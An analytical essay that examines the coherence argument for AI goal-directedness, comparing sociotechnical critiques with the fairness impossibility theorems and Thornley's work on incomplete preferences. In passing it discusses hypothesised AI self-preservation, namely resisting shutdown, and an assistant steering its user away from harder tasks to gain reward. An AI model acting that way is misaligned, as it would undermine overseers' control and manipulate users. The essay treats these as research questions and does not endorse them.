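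Step 3 is a deduction from steps 1 and 2, so the formalism trap does not apply to it. The trap fits step 4 best, because readers who inferred "will resist shutdown" directly from "has a utility function" had replaced an everyday idea of goals with a mathematical one. Ngo made this diagnosis in 2021 without using the term "trap". The fit is only partial, because Selbst and colleagues were writing about contested concepts, and it is not obvious that "goal" is one of them.

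### Whether "goal" is like "fairness"

Two people might agree on every fact about a hiring test, including who passes, how well it predicts good work and why some applicants went to worse schools. They could still disagree about whether the test is fair, because they disagree about whether the employer owes those applicants anything. Selbst and colleagues think a community should be able to settle that question openly and change its mind later.

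If two people disagreed about whether a robot has a goal but knew what it would do in every situation, including when someone reached for the off switch, they would have little left to argue about except the word "goal". The word can matter morally in other settings, such as when a court asks whether a company's software set out to deceive its customers. But step 4 is a prediction about behaviour, and for that purpose "goal" is undefined rather than contestable.

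Researchers can sometimes repair an undefined concept by finding a better definition. *Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching page about the traps, links the formalism trap to construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Income, for example, partly reflects a person's socioeconomic status but misses wealth and education. An unrestricted utility function is a much worse measure of goal-directedness, because some such function fits any behaviour.

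Fernandez's definition and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem are both attempts at a better measure. Selbst and colleagues say that solving the problem of fairness takes more than better mathematical expressions, but those might be enough for goals.

Some other words in the debate, such as "safe", are more like "fairness". Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve the vagueness in debates about whether an AI system is safe, and that people also have to deliberate about the politics of its development and the context of its use. That is plausible, because two people can predict the same accidents and still disagree about how many are acceptable and who should bear them. The coherence argument, however, was about what machines will do.

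### Whether consultation would have found the gap

Selbst and colleagues recommend studying the setting, working with the people a system will affect and letting them challenge it. If Omohundro had done this in 2007, he would probably have found preferential gaps quickly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to call either option better, and a slightly higher salary in the second country might not change that.

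But Omohundro already accepted that people violate the axioms, and his prediction was about machines. Answering him required showing that an agent can have a gap in its preferences without ending up worse off, which interviews could not have shown. Thornley showed it by following an agent through a tree of possible trades.

Selbst and colleagues also urge computer scientists to collaborate with experts in other fields, which might have worked here. An economist who knew Aumann's 1962 paper could have told Omohundro that his derivation did not address the completeness axiom. The correction eventually came from a philosopher, which suggests that widening the range of experts mattered more than asking the public.

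Sociotechnical critics had already come close to this point. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) draw on Ruth Chang, the philosopher who had suggested the money pump with the egg and the album. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, but they are not equally good. Dobbe and colleagues use her work to examine an approach to moral uncertainty associated with the philosopher William MacAskill. They note that the approach works only if, for any two actions, one is better or they are equal. This requirement is completeness, and they questioned it more than three years before Thornley's post.

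But Dobbe and colleagues were discussing the human values that designers try to build into AI systems. Their main example is Amazon's face-recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union compared photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs and got false matches, 40% of which were for people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the software's confidence threshold too low for such a serious use. Dobbe and colleagues asked who should decide what counts as safe in such disputes. Step 1 depends on whether a machine with gaps in its own preferences would lose money to a trader, which is a separate question.

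In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues applied the idea of abstraction traps to AI safety research. They criticised the field's formal work for often relying on assumptions such as "perfectly rational agents", and wanted discussion to move away from narrow thought experiments about paperclip-maximising robots. They were right to be suspicious of that assumption, but their criticism is too broad to show where the argument fails, because it applies to transitivity as much as to completeness. A supporter of the argument could also agree that perfect rationality is unrealistic and reply that a sufficiently capable machine will come close to it.

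### When mathematics corrected a dispute about fairness

Fairness research also has an example of mathematics correcting overconfidence. In 2016 ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. It found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides had a reasonable definition of fairness and figures to support their position.

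Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings were connected. Call the share of a group that reoffends its base rate, p. Precision is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend. The true-positive rate is the share of reoffenders who get the label, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get it. For any group,

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate

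Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a true-positive rate of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that 50% of one group and 20% of the other reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 300 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 75 | 30 |
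| Precision | 300/375 = 80% | 120/150 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as one in the second, although the label means an 80% chance of reoffending in both groups. We could remove this difference by labelling another 90 innocent people in the second group, which would raise its false-positive rate to 15%. But then only 120 of the 240 labelled people in the second group would reoffend, so the label would mean a 50% chance of reoffending there and still 80% in the first group.

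In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true-positive rates had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS gave the high-risk label to a larger share of Black than white defendants who reoffended.

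Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. In each group, the share of people with a given score who reoffend should match that score. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A method can approximately meet all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The result applies to a panel of human judges as well as to an algorithm.

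These theorems helped correct the formalism trap. Someone who treated one of the formulas as the whole of fairness could now see that it ruled out another reasonable formula. Selbst and colleagues cite both results as evidence that mathematics cannot choose between conflicting definitions, so their case against formalism depends partly on formal proofs. Kleinberg and colleagues agreed about the limits of their work and did not recommend one definition over another. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

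### Two readings of the impossibility results

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives a favourable account of such mathematics. It describes computing as a "formalizer", because a programmer has to state exactly what a system should achieve, and other people can then object. In bail hearings, for instance, the law is concerned with whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone, but many tools predict whether she will miss a court date, which people often do because they have no transport or have confused the time. Once someone has written the prediction down, a lawyer can point out that it covers the wrong risk.

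Formalising a goal can also show that a policy is ambiguous. Suppose a government wants to protect families from sudden losses of income. It could try to minimise the number of families who fall into hardship, or to reduce the risk for the family most likely to fall into it. Abebe and colleagues report that in some cases these two aims rank families in exactly opposite orders of priority.

They also describe computing as "rebuttal", with the impossibility results as an example. A critic who finds a flaw in one risk score can be told that a better score is coming, but a proof about every possible risk score rules out that reply. Both roles have parallels in the dispute about AI. Omohundro's attempted derivation made his claim exact enough to check, and Thornley's agent was a rebuttal of every version of step 1 that relies on the cited theorems.

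Abebe and colleagues warn that a rebuttal can lead people to work on the wrong problem. When researchers showed that commercial face-analysis software made more errors on women and on people with darker skin, Microsoft and IBM reported improving its accuracy. But critics who oppose any police use of face recognition don't want a more accurate version. Similarly, Thornley's post prompted at least one reader to look for better coherence theorems, though the reader could instead have asked whether any such theorem was the right way to predict what AI will do. Abebe and colleagues also worry that policymakers who learn what a tool cannot do will dismiss it entirely, and someone who learns that step 1 has no proof might wrongly conclude that AI will not have dangerous goals.

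In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) accepts the proofs of the impossibility results but argues that the dilemma arises because researchers look at one decision in isolation, an approach he calls formal algorithmic fairness. He compares it to judging college applicants only on their grades and test scores, which treats similar applicants alike but preserves the effects of unequal schools.

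His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, has two parts. Reformers should reduce the social inequalities that affect people before the decision, and reduce the harm to people the decision goes against. The first part could work because the conflict in the theorems disappears when base rates are equal. As an example of the second, if everyone with a high-risk label got a lift to court instead of being jailed, the false-positive rates in the table would still be 15% and 3.75%, but the 75 innocent people in the first group would have much less reason to complain.

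Green's reply doesn't help a judge who has to use a risk score now, because equalising base rates could take decades. But it does identify a problem that nobody could find by checking Chouldechova's proof. The formula takes the base rate, p, as given, but in practice p usually comes from arrest records, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

A similar criticism of the coherence argument would question studying one ideal agent. People who worry about AI want to know which systems companies will build, what those systems will be able to do and who will be able to stop them. Thornley's correction shows that one answer about an ideal agent was wrong, but leaves open whether such an agent was a good model to start with.

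### Rejecting expected utility on wider grounds

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. They reject its assumptions that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that a safe AI is one that satisfies the preferences of one or more people.

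They do identify the specific error in step 1. They published in August 2024, eighteen months after Thornley's post, and credit him and Petersen with the argument about completeness, and Shah, Ngo and Bales with the argument that some utility function fits almost any behaviour. So they spread other people's corrections to a wider audience.

They also go further than Thornley, who took no position on whether rationality requires complete preferences. They think his and Petersen's work casts doubt on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle Gustafsson used to argue that rationality does require them. If they are right, defenders of this requirement cannot reply that an agent with incomplete preferences avoids losses only by being irrational.

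They also object on computational grounds, citing work by Camara showing that agents with certain simple utility functions can calculate their choices quickly, while agents with many other utility functions cannot. Suppose an AI prefers a road network if a lorry can visit every town and return for less than a fixed cost. With 20 towns there are about 60,000 trillion possible round trips. Some methods avoid checking every trip, but nobody knows one that stays fast for every large network. The AI may therefore be unable to tell which of two networks it prefers. It could approximate, or it could adopt simpler preferences that it can apply consistently. This is a reason to doubt step 2 even if completeness were not a problem.

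Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that these objections rest on formal grounds. They see an arguably deeper problem in that expected-utility theory specifies how an agent should satisfy its preferences but not which preferences are worth having. It also treats a preference as a ranking, without the reasons behind it. Suppose a woman chooses a long train journey over a short flight. She might care about the climate, fear flying or want time to read. We can't predict from her choice alone whether she would take a night bus, but we might be able to if we knew her reasons.

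They propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person judges the options separately on each value that matters to her, weighs those judgements against each other where she can, and acts on the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps. They also argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

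These may be good reasons to abandon expected utility as an account of human values or as a target for design, but they don't depend on whether Thornley is right. An agent could have complete preferences and still have terrible ones, and even if a theorem proved that every AI must maximise expected utility, we still wouldn't know what an assistant owes its user. So someone could accept the whole wider critique without noticing that step 1 lacked a proof.

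Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on formal ideas about incomplete preferences in their design proposal. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for a good summary and 4 for a good tax return. If it tries to maximize its total points across all its tasks, it has a reason to talk its user out of asking for help with taxes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences only between futures with the same sequence of requests at the same times. It would still try to do each task well, but it would not prefer an easier list of tasks. They adapt this idea from Thornley's proposal for AI that accepts shutdown, and they admit it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

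### Who chooses the model, and why it persuades

Thornley could show that step 1 lacked a proof without explaining why so many people had found it convincing. Sociotechnical critics have a plausible partial explanation. Selbst and colleagues observe that computer scientists learn to value portable work, meaning work that others can reuse in any setting, and to see it as more skilful and elegant. Omohundro's prediction was extremely portable, since he said it would hold "no matter what you start with".

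That generality was also useful. In 2007 nobody knew how engineers would build advanced AI, so studying any particular machine might have been a waste of time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this was the original appeal of expected-utility theory for people trying to predict advanced AI. They suggest alternatives that make different assumptions, such as studying how a particular training method shapes a system, what kinds of AI will be profitable, or which systems will survive competition. An analysis of training may become useless when methods change, but economic and evolutionary analyses depend less on any one design.

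The choice also affects who counts as an expert. If danger follows from the nature of rational choice, decision theorists are the people to ask. If it depends on what companies reward during training and how they supervise the results, engineers, regulators and the people who work alongside the systems all know something relevant. Andrus and colleagues argue that AI researchers claim authority over public problems by presenting them as technically tractable. Their argument doesn't show that anyone adopted expected utility to gain influence, since a writer who sincerely believed the theorems would have cited them in the same way.
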